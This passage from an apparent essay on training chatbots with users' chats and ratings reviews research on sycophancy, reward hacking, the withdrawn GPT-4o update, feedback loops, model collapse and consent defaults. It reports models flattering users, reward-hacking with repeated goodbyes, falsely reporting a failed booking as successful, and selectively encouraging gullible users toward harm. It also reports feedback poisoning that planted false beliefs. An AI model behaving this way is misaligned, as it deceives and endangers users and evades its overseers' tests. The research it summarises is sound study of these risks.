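With w at 0, the accurate reply leads by 0.3, and the formula gives it a 57% chance of being preferred. With w at 0.44, the flattering reply leads by only 0.008, so the two are almost equally likely to be preferred. But some training methods generate several replies and reinforce only the one with the highest score. With w at 0.44, the flattering reply would beat the accurate one every time under such a method. A small change in a weight can therefore change behaviour a lot, even if nobody at the company decided that flattery is good.

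A thumbs-up rates a single reply, so it doesn't fit directly into the formula, which needs a comparison between replies. A company can train a separate reward model to predict how likely a reply is to get a thumbs-up, and add that prediction to the total.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's chatbot on feedback from its users. Users could add a heart to a reply, which they did for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts, and randomly assigned real users to one of the three. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

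| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1 heart per thousand replies to 1.28. The drop in helpfulness, which Meta measured with another reward model, is harder to dismiss. The paper's summary describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, but the reported scores for both fell, though helpfulness fell only slightly in the version with the lower weight.

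The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. People often add a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This could matter for someone like the daughter, whose first question left out what she wanted to know.

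Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may be least likely to check whether a reply is true.

The reward model also tended to give appropriate refusals lower scores, because people seldom like being refused. Filtering such cases out of the data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this bias. They also found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This is only a correlation, but it gives a company a commercial reason to seek more hearts.

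### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were then using. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

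The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the worked example, this corresponds to raising w. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated these causes. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

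The update also passed OpenAI's checks before release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reaction over theirs, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn good ratings.

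OpenAI's release checks had no test for sycophancy, and the company said it was adding one. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or a bad "personality", even if user trials went well. It planned an extra trial phase for users who opt in. It had not announced this update, but promised to announce even subtle ones in future.

OpenAI did not say it would stop using the ratings. Keeping them is defensible, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That sounds like a better target, although somebody could be satisfied for months with a chatbot that always takes their side.

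### Do people prefer flattery?

Many people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, though not everyone does. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

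People may also fail to notice that flattery makes advice worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those who got a less agreeable one. Across this and two related experiments, with 2,405 participants in all, people rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. In one of the experiments, telling some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had made no clear difference to the effect.

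The same researchers tested eleven models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster about half the time. Some human readers may have done so too, since the researchers counted only the forum's overall verdict. The models included GPT-4o, so the figures may not describe today's chatbots.

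Sycophancy may also have effects that build up slowly. In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day, while a control group used none. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with others. The difference is small and self-reported, so it is weak evidence that flattery seriously harms a typical user, but even a small effect could matter across hundreds of millions of people.

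*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers an explanation for the growth in confidence. Even a perfectly rational person will become surer of a guess if a chatbot gives her only examples that fit it and she takes them as a fair sample, although she has learned nothing about whether the guess is true. In an experiment with number sequences, people's confidence rose over three rounds even when they used a GPT model with its default behaviour. The same could happen to the daughter if she asked for signs that the doctors had caught the cancer early and the chatbot listed only those.

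These experiments make it likely that a company that trains its models to give responses users like will often reward flattery. They don't establish why commercial models are sycophantic, since sycophancy could also come from paid reviewers' preferences or from the text the models first learned to imitate.

### Learning whom to manipulate

If some people reward flattery and others dislike it, a model can earn the most approval by flattering only those who like it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to do this. They repeatedly trained a small chatbot on positive and negative ratings from users played by other language models.

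At first, the chatbot behaved well in nearly all of the test situations. Within a few rounds of training, it learned harmful ways to earn approval. When a travel-booking tool failed, simulated users tended to react badly to hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

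In the most worrying experiment, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. Only 2% of them would reward encouragement, and their background details suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Using clues in the conversation, the trained model encouraged these users and gave sensible advice to the rest. The effect remained when the researchers removed the direct statement that these users were gullible.

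Average test scores can easily miss this. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as before training. Its written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, because it usually justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove bad conversations before training helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

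These results may not describe ChatGPT. The users were simulated, the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and the models were small even for 2024. The researchers admit that one of their four settings, in which users had a good experience after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic. They also trained the models mainly for user approval, whereas a company would combine it with other rewards.

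The GPT-4o update and Meta's hearts both support the milder part of their prediction, that real users' approval can make a chatbot more ingratiating. Neither company reported testing whether its model treated susceptible people differently, so the more serious part remains unconfirmed outside simulations. Chatbots with memory now have far more information about each user than the simulated therapist had, which would make such targeting easier to learn. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

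### What models gain from real conversations

Training on conversations can also improve models, and researchers have measured some of the gains. Much of the evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Meta's researchers trained a small Llama model on these conversations. When a user's next message suggested that a reply was inadequate, the model used that message to rewrite the reply, and the researchers trained it to prefer the new version. An AI judge compared the model's replies to new requests with the original ChatGPT replies. The model won 32.5% of these comparisons before this training and 52% after it. Ten human raters also preferred the trained model to the earlier one about 73% of the time.

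Users' complaints accounted for only part of that gain. When the researchers had the model rewrite its replies without seeing the complaints, it still reached 46.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising on real requests, and the feedback added about six more points. A well-publicised rise in reasoning scores, from 26.5% to 31.8%, came from simulated users who pointed out mistakes in maths solutions, so it doesn't measure the value of real chats.

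Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten people. Companies therefore have a reason to want chats from many kinds of users, not only from a few enthusiasts.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes another method, which needs no reward model. The software looks at each word of the chatbot's reply and compares two probabilities: how likely the model was to write that word originally, and how likely it would have been if it had already seen the user's next message. The training signal is the logarithm of their ratio:

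signal = log (probability with the user's next message / original probability)

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no", but the model adds an explanation and the user complains. If seeing the complaint beforehand would have lowered the probability of the first unwanted word from 60% to 15%, the training signal for that word is log(0.15/0.60), or about −1.4. Training on this negative signal makes the word less likely next time, while a positive signal makes a word more likely.

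Qwen3-8B, a small open model, modestly improved all five of its benchmark scores after training on 14,000 conversations. For example, its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85%, and its score on a knowledge test from 62.5% to 63.3%. A smaller version gained eight points on a general test of chat quality but lost about one point on hard maths and coding questions.

These gains don't show how much a leading commercial model would improve, because it would start from a much higher level. They are also poor evidence that a company needs an opt-out default, because the people in WildChat shared their chats as part of a deal.

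### How reliable is user feedback?

Feedback from users is noisy because some users give bad instructions, contradict themselves or reward the wrong things. In the Meta study, keeping every rewritten reply raised the model's score by only 2.5 points, while filtering out poor ones first raised it by 23.4.

Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users praised the chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused. They also trained two models to favour replies that users had praised and avoid those that users had complained about. Training on one of their two collections of chats lowered one model's score on a test of realistic, complex questions from 26.0 to 21.3 and left the other model's score almost unchanged.

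Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such studies underestimate feedback because AI judges can't recognise the improvements. They had models revise replies from real conversations with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge comparing the large model's two revisions picked the fixed one 34% of the time.

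The study is a useful warning about AI judges, but it doesn't settle whether training on complaints makes models better. It tested revisions of single replies, not a model trained on many complaints, and it isn't surprising that a model satisfies a complaint better after reading it. The study also relied on an AI judge to measure whether a problem was fixed. That judge agreed well with human annotators on artificial conversations but only weakly on real ones.

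Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only about 48% of the complaints applied to everyone who asks the same question. The rest were personal. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the chatbot should remember this for that user but shouldn't give everyone else vegan recipes. A company that trains one shared model has to separate the two kinds of complaint, or it will impose some users' preferences on others.

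### Chats and safety classifiers

Anthropic's claim that users' chats make its safety classifiers more accurate is plausible, but the company gave no measurements to support it when it announced its 2025 policy, so outsiders can't tell how large the benefit is.

Suppose one chat in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million chats, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms while finding at most 100 dangerous chats. If the company halved the error rate, it would avoid about 5,000 of those false alarms, one of which might be over a daughter's question about morphine. To do that, it needs examples of harmless questions that look dangerous, and real chats are a natural source.

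Training a classifier also avoids some of the risks of training a chatbot, because a classifier only produces a label or a score. It can't write out the mother's letter or flatter anyone, although it does affect which questions from other people the company blocks. The benefits of a better classifier can't justify using the same chats to train a chatbot to earn approval, since a company can train the classifier without using the chats to train a chatbot this way.

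### One user can influence everyone's model

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a dishonest user might be able to change a model for everybody using only ordinary prompts and ratings. In their simulations, a few hundred misleading ratings mixed in with normal feedback made small open models more likely to accept false statements about an invented animal and about financial news, and more likely to write insecure code. The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only such scores might not notice the problem.

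In these experiments, adding more feedback from honest users did surprisingly little to reduce one dishonest user's effect on the model. The false claims showed up mainly when the model had to choose between two given answers. They rarely appeared in answers to open questions unless the amount of misleading feedback was very large. The insecure code appeared more often, in 60% of the answers to open-ended coding tasks.

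Hillel and colleagues couldn't test commercial providers' safeguards, and contacted major providers about the problem. One obvious defence is to look for many similar ratings from the same account. De-identification makes this harder, because a company that has cut the link between chats and accounts can no longer see that hundreds of ratings came from one person. It would have to check for manipulation before cutting the link.

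### What users would need to be told

OpenAI calls its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which presents the goal of the training as its result. OpenAI also meant the GPT-4o update to be an improvement. Someone who leaves the setting on may reasonably expect the chatbot to learn facts or correct mistakes, without suspecting that it might also learn what people like to hear.

Training on one person's conversations can change how a model responds to other people. Research consent rules offer little guidance on disclosing this. The Common Rule doesn't require investigators to describe how taking part might make things worse for strangers, because in most studies one volunteer's answers don't change how anyone treats the next patient. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a person who authorises something takes on some responsibility for what follows, so she should know about effects on other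 people as well as on herself.

A single conversation like the daughter's makes almost no difference to the model, so a company could fairly object that a warning would make users feel responsible for something they can't control. But the company asks millions of people for the same permission because their chats make a difference together, and it can describe that combined effect without exaggerating any one person's part.

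A developer could explain in a few sentences which reactions it uses, whether it rewards the model for earning approval, and that such rewards can make replies more flattering. That risk is clearly foreseeable after the events of 2025. The explanation would be most useful beside the rating buttons, especially where a single tap can release the whole chat even if the user has opted out. Someone who adds a heart to say thank you probably doesn't mean to make the model's replies to everyone else more cheerful.

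Better disclosure about training would still leave out the people affected by the trained model. If the daughter turns training off, her mother's letter stays out of future training, but she still uses a model shaped by other people's approval, and the effects may build up from one model to the next. The simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that the users most at risk are those who resemble the people whose approval reinforced the model's bad behaviour. For example, a lonely person's thumbs-up could change how the chatbot treats another lonely person, even one who has opted out of training.

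## What happens when models and users shape each other over repeated rounds?

Suppose a chatbot usually ends its medical answers with a list of questions for the doctor. After a few weeks, the daughter starts asking for the list herself, because she has learned that the chatbot writes good ones. If the company trains its next model on her chats and millions like them, it will find that users often ask for such lists. Some of them always wanted one, while others picked up the habit from the last model, and the company can't easily tell them apart.

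In this feedback loop, a model shapes what users write, and those chats shape the next model. The experiments with hearts and flattery mostly tested a single model. Over many rounds of training and release, a small effect could fade, stay the same or grow. Mathematicians have worked out when each happens under simplified assumptions, but studies of real users have so far measured only parts of the loop.

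### When does retraining settle down?

A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on what happened, the forecast looks right.

Let θ stand for a model's weights, and D(θ) for the data people produce once that model is in use. The company releases a model, collects the new data, and picks the next model to fit them:

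θ_(t+1) = the θ with the smallest average error on data from D(θ_t)

The process has settled when a model is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always reaches such a stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error rises as a model moves away from the best fit, and β measures how abruptly the slope of the error can change. People must react mildly to changes in the model, compared with how clearly the data determine the best one. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, less than a thousandth of the distance remains after ten rounds.

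If people react too strongly to a model's predictions, repeated retraining may never produce a stable model. For example, when a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may crowd onto it. The retrained app then predicts a jam, drivers stay away, and the forecasts could keep alternating forever.

A stable result may not be a good one, because it only has to fit data that the model helped to produce. The bank's forecasts could be stable and accurate even though many borrowers would have repaid at a lower rate. Stability also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible error. In an example based on one from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin would land heads 60% of the time if nobody made a forecast, but each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds a quarter of a point to the chance of heads. Retraining settles on a forecast of 63.3%, which is then the true chance of heads. Announcing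 70% would give a lower squared error, even though the true chance would then be only 65%, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

This theorem doesn't apply directly to large language models, because their error doesn't have the simple bowl shape it requires. But it suggests a risk that a flattering chatbot could be stable too, if flattered users come to expect flattery and reward it.

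Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. He assumes that people's behaviour depends partly on something the model can't influence, such as the quality of a video. Suppose watch time depends 10% on a video's quality and 90% on the platform's previous prediction. Each round of retraining then keeps 90% of the previous model's error, so about 12% of the original error remains after 20 rounds. Retraining can still work when the model's influence is even stronger if the company penalises large predictions, although it may then recover only the ranking of the videos and not their exact quality.

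For a chatbot, whether a program runs could correspond to quality. But a liking for flattery could too, if people had it before they used a chatbot. Hardt's result suggests that retraining selects for whatever doesn't depend on the model, which may not be good for users.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that the loop could eventually leave a whole population confident in false beliefs that new evidence no longer changes. The cause would be double counting. Suppose the daughter half suspects that sugar makes cancer grow faster, and says so in her chats. The next model learns from many such chats and becomes slightly more likely to agree. She takes its agreement as independent support, although some of it came from people like her, and her later chats pass her added confidence to the following model.

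In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number, and each person keeps receiving fresh but noisy evidence. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group reaches the truth if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ ≤ 1

Above 1, it is certain not to. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough for lock-in.

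This makes lock-in look almost inevitable for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but only because the AI adds up all the users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the number of users would cancel out. Lock-in would then require λ₂ to be above 1, meaning people trust the chatbot more than themselves. Some may do so on medical questions. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking counteracts lock-in.

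They also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents, which repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. However, the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the simulation illustrates the idea but doesn't show that people behave this way.

For evidence about people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that researchers have also used for training experiments. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages over a year. On their main measure, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of these models. When they followed the most active 1% of users,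 all six analyses pointed to a fall after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not.

They call this evidence preliminary, and it is even weaker as evidence of a loop. People may ask a new version about different things just because it behaves differently. That would show that models influence users, but a loop also requires that users' chats shaped the new version, and outsiders don't know how much they did. The paper also describes WildChat as free of self-selection, but *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) notes that WildChat's users opted in.

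Zhu and colleagues studied about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 people. Users settled into their own ways of phrasing requests within a few sessions, and were 5 to 50 times more likely to reuse phrases they had tried early on. But when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they started experimenting again. These findings are about phrasing rather than beliefs, so they don't refute the lock-in hypothesis, but they suggest that a new model can loosen habits as well as reinforce them.

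### Do users start to sound alike?

People seem to copy a chat model's wording about as much as they copy each other's. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured how much more likely each side of a WildChat conversation was to use a word just after the other side had used it. For common nouns, the increase was about 14 percentage points for users, close to the 10 to 13 points in two collections of conversations between people, and 44 points for ChatGPT. Some of this reflects a shared topic, since two parties discussing chemotherapy will both use the word. In short chats about a navigation task, *Mind the Style* (2026) found no clear sign that people copied the chatbot's style.

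The evidence of narrowing is stronger when people write with a model's help. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several controlled experiments in which people who used a model wrote more similar essays, and people who got story ideas from one wrote better but more similar stories. The paper also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which the language became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. Switching to another company's chatbot may not prevent this, because *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that styles converge even across companies. But the size of these effects depends on how similarity is measured. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that one common
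 measure reflects the length of texts before it reflects their similarity.

There is less evidence about opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant biased towards one side. Posts by people who had the assistant shifted towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. If most people used a few models with similar leanings, opinions across society could become less varied, but an experiment with one writing task can't show that this is happening.

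### Training on a model's own words

A chat contains the model's words as well as the user's. If a 40-word question gets a 360-word reply, the model wrote 90% of the text, and the user may also have copied part of the question from a chatbot. If a company trains a new model on whole chats, the new model partly learns to imitate the old one. The company can instead leave the old model's replies out of training or replace them with better ones written by reviewers.

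In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it generate new text. They trained the next model on that output and repeated the process. After nine generations, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. They called this degradation model collapse.

Rare content tends to disappear first. Suppose one text in 10,000 mentions a particular rare cancer, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 10,000 texts. The chance that none of them mentions the cancer is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those texts would have no information about the cancer, and neither would later models trained only on its output.

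The usual reply is that companies don't have to throw the human text away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when researchers kept the real data and added generated data to it. Hardt gives a simple formula for a related case, in which every round includes fresh human text. If a share λ of each round's data comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh, then after t rounds

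remaining difference from human text = λ^t × original difference

When λ is 0.8, about 11% of the difference remains after ten rounds. The formula assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the sampling problem that makes rare content vanish. It also assumes that the model hasn't influenced the fresh text, which is only partly true of users' messages.

Researchers still disagree about model collapse, partly because they define it differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions across 28 papers. In one of Shumailov's experiments, the error rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which counts as collapse under some of those definitions but not others. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete their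 old data after each round.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on generated data and says a high enough share of real data is critical for preventing it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when the real data is kept, a model trained on the growing mixture of real and generated data can be worse than one trained only on real data. But developers already use a lot of generated text and their models keep improving, so a general collapse looks unlikely. Losing rare content is a more realistic concern, which Schaeffer and colleagues take seriously, and it could affect people with unusual illnesses or ways of speaking.

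### Does a model's bad habit grow?

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows when each model learns from the one before. They gave open models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or cynicism about people. When they restarted each round from the original model and trained it to imitate the previous model's text, the trait usually held steady or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, it grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

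The results changed when the researchers used preference training and started each round from the previous round's model. Each new model learned to favour its predecessor's replies over the original model's, and superstitious optimism increased in most runs, sometimes to an extreme. This growth mostly disappeared when each round started from the original model.

Roe and colleagues' preference experiments didn't test sycophancy and involved no users. They simulated people who always prefer the newest model, whereas real users might tire of relentless optimism. Still, the experiments suggest that a company takes a greater risk by repeatedly updating one model on users' preferences than by going back to an earlier version each time. Theories of the whole loop between models and users, as in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), also let users' tastes change,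 but testing them would mean following real users through several rounds of training.

### Who is missing from the data?

The chats in each round come only from users who opted in to training or didn't opt out. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users have a serious illness, and everyone writes the same amount. If half of the ill users opt out but only a tenth of the others do, the ill users' share of the data falls from 10% to 5.8%. Opt-in could skew the data more. If 10% of the ill users opt in and 30% of the others do, the ill users' share falls to 3.6%.

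| Rule | Ill users in the data | Other users in the data | Ill users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone included | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Opt-out | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| Opt-in | 10 | 270 | 3.6% |

The skew depends on the ratio between the two groups' opt-in rates, not on how many people opt in overall. If 20% of both groups opted in, the ill users' share would stay at 10%. A group keener to opt in could be over-represented. If the 100 users were programmers, and 40% of them opted in compared with 10% of everyone else, they would supply about 31% of the data.

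No chatbot company has published figures like these, but medical researchers have studied who lets them reuse health records. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies, one of which compared the two approaches directly. In that study, Australian researchers who wanted to link children's vaccination and hospital records randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to receive an opt-in or opt-out letter. Of the mothers assigned to the opt-in letter, 21.3% opted in, while 95.6% of those assigned to the opt-out letter did not opt out.

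Mothers with a university education were more than three times as likely to opt in as those who had left school at about 16. Older and richer mothers were also more likely to opt in. The researchers found no such differences under opt-out. With only 25 refusals, they could easily have missed some differences, but so few refusals couldn't have skewed the data much.

In a study of breast cancer patients in New Zealand, 13% of those who had not consented had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who had. Some of the patients who had not consented may never have seen a form, so this doesn't show that the sickest patients refused. Either way, data from only the patients who consented would underrepresent advanced cancer. If something similar happened with chats, a model would learn less from families facing advanced cancer.

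The risk that opt-in will produce a low or selective response is probably the best evidence-based argument for an opt-out default. Dutch medical research rules already allow researchers to go without consent if asking would produce such a response and they couldn't correct for it, provided the research is in the public interest and the patient hasn't objected. However, opt-in doesn't always produce a low response. Across the opt-in studies, about 57% of people agreed when researchers asked by post, but about 90% did when the question was part of registration or intake. A chatbot company can also ask at sign-up, although people may be less willing to help a company than a hospital.

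The skew can also go the other way. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would want for their data. Younger, poorer and less educated people generally asked for less, so a company that bought data at a fixed price would get too much of it from them. Lin and Strulov-Shlain calculated that by choosing how to ask with representativeness in mind, a company could reduce the skew by about 46% and lose only about 8% of the volume. The best way of asking depended on the price, so their results don't support using one default everywhere.

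A company could instead try to correct the skew afterwards by giving more weight to chats from the underrepresented group. But it may not be able to identify those chats once it has unlinked them from accounts, and showing a model the same few chats more often makes memorisation more likely. *DiPPS* (2022) proposes collecting data from people who refused, with noise added before they send it, and using that data to estimate what is missing. The noise protects their privacy, but the company would still be collecting data from people who had said no.

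Under either default, the skew could grow from one round to the next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites evidence that people use a model less after seeing it make mistakes. If a chatbot served ill users badly because it had learned little from them, they might use it less and supply even fewer chats for the next model. One person's refusal would then slightly affect other people like her, so the choice would not concern only her. Researchers have not measured this predicted effect in a chatbot, and it may be small because companies also train on public text and reviewers' answers.

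## Is individual consent the right test?

The daughter's choice affects other people, though the usual test is only whether she agreed. If seriously ill people and their families keep their chats out of training, later models may serve others like them worse. If she agrees, a letter about her mother becomes training data, and her reactions help train a chatbot that strangers will use.

Some people think a company needn't ask a user before training on her conversations, as long as it tells her and lets her refuse. Others think it must ask. Many privacy scholars think her answer settles very little, whether she agrees or refuses, and some would ask a group instead.

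### Notice and an easy opt-out are enough

Companies that train on chats by default seem to think they owe users only clear notice and an easy way to opt out. Their reasoning is roughly that training on a chat is unlikely to hurt the person who wrote it, better models benefit everyone, and requiring opt-in would leave them with too few chats or an unrepresentative set.

Defenders of this view can say that low-risk uses don't need consent, so they don't have to treat silence as consent. A shopkeeper who notices what customers ask, and trains new staff to answer those questions, doesn't need anybody's permission. In *Murky Consent*, the privacy law scholar Daniel Solove (2024) is scathing about notice and choice in general, but even he thinks it might be appropriate when the risks are low. He argues that many people don't want a company to bother them with requests, and that asking about everything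 makes people take consent less seriously when it matters.

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the claim about risk is true of most chats. But it barely applies to the hospital letter, which a reviewer might read or an agent might post online.

The argument that opt-in consent would leave too little training data is weaker for the largest companies than for small ones. If only 5% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had opted in, OpenAI could still have trained on the chats of 25 million people. At the same rate, a new company with 100,000 users would have had chats from 5,000. The main difficulty for a large company is that users who opt in might differ from those who don't. It could run an opt-in trial to measure any difference and publish the results.

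The claim that everyone benefits can support a stronger argument based on fairness. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from others' cooperation owe a share in return. The daughter got a clear explanation partly because earlier users' chats had improved the model, so perhaps she owes her own chats to the next family. Robert Nozick replied in 1974 with the example of neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. He argued that you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, even if you have enjoyed listening, because people can't put you in their debt by giving you benefits you didn't ask for.

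Nozick's reply is less convincing here because the daughter chose to use the chatbot. But if she owes anyone, she owes the other users, not the company that collects her chats. A subscriber has also already paid the company. And a company that lets people opt out and keep using the same model evidently doesn't think they owe it their chats.

### Only an opt-in respects the user

For people who insist on opt-in, the size of the risk matters little. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets, and leaves no trace. He hasn't harmed you, but he has wronged you, because you should decide who sleeps there. On this view, a company that trains on the daughter's letter without asking has done something similar, even if nothing ever leaks. Solove says of inaction that "it signifies nothing," so a user's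 failure to opt out would not count as permission.

The argument has a moral premise, that using someone's private conversation without permission wrongs her even when it doesn't hurt her. Its other premise, that leaving a default setting unchanged doesn't give permission, is partly factual because it depends on what the user knew.

A defender of the default could appeal to the philosopher Joseph Raz, whose account of consent allows that an omission can be consent. *Consent as a Free Pass*, by the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020), quotes his conditions. The person must believe that her omission will change what someone else may do, and that it will do so because she has that belief. She must also believe that observers will understand it this way. Someone who finds the training switch, understands it and deliberately leaves it on could meet all of these conditions, while someone who has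 never heard of it can't meet any, yet the company sees the same setting in both cases. Most of the British users who had left training on had never heard of the switch.

A better objection is that a chat isn't much like a house, because it takes place on the company's servers and the company's model wrote most of the words. If the daughter asks how long to boil an egg, the company seems more like the shopkeeper, and it would be odd to say it wronged her by learning from the question. The letter is more like the bedroom. The case for opt-in is therefore much stronger for some chats than for others, but a company can't always tell which are which before reading them.

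Solove argues that opt-in doesn't work either, because people click "accept" to make the request go away. He cites a 2008 study that found the average privacy notice ran to 2,514 words and estimated that reading notices would take about 201 hours a year. By 2018, the policies of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words. Thousands of organisations handle each person's data, so if they all asked properly, nobody could give the requests any thought.

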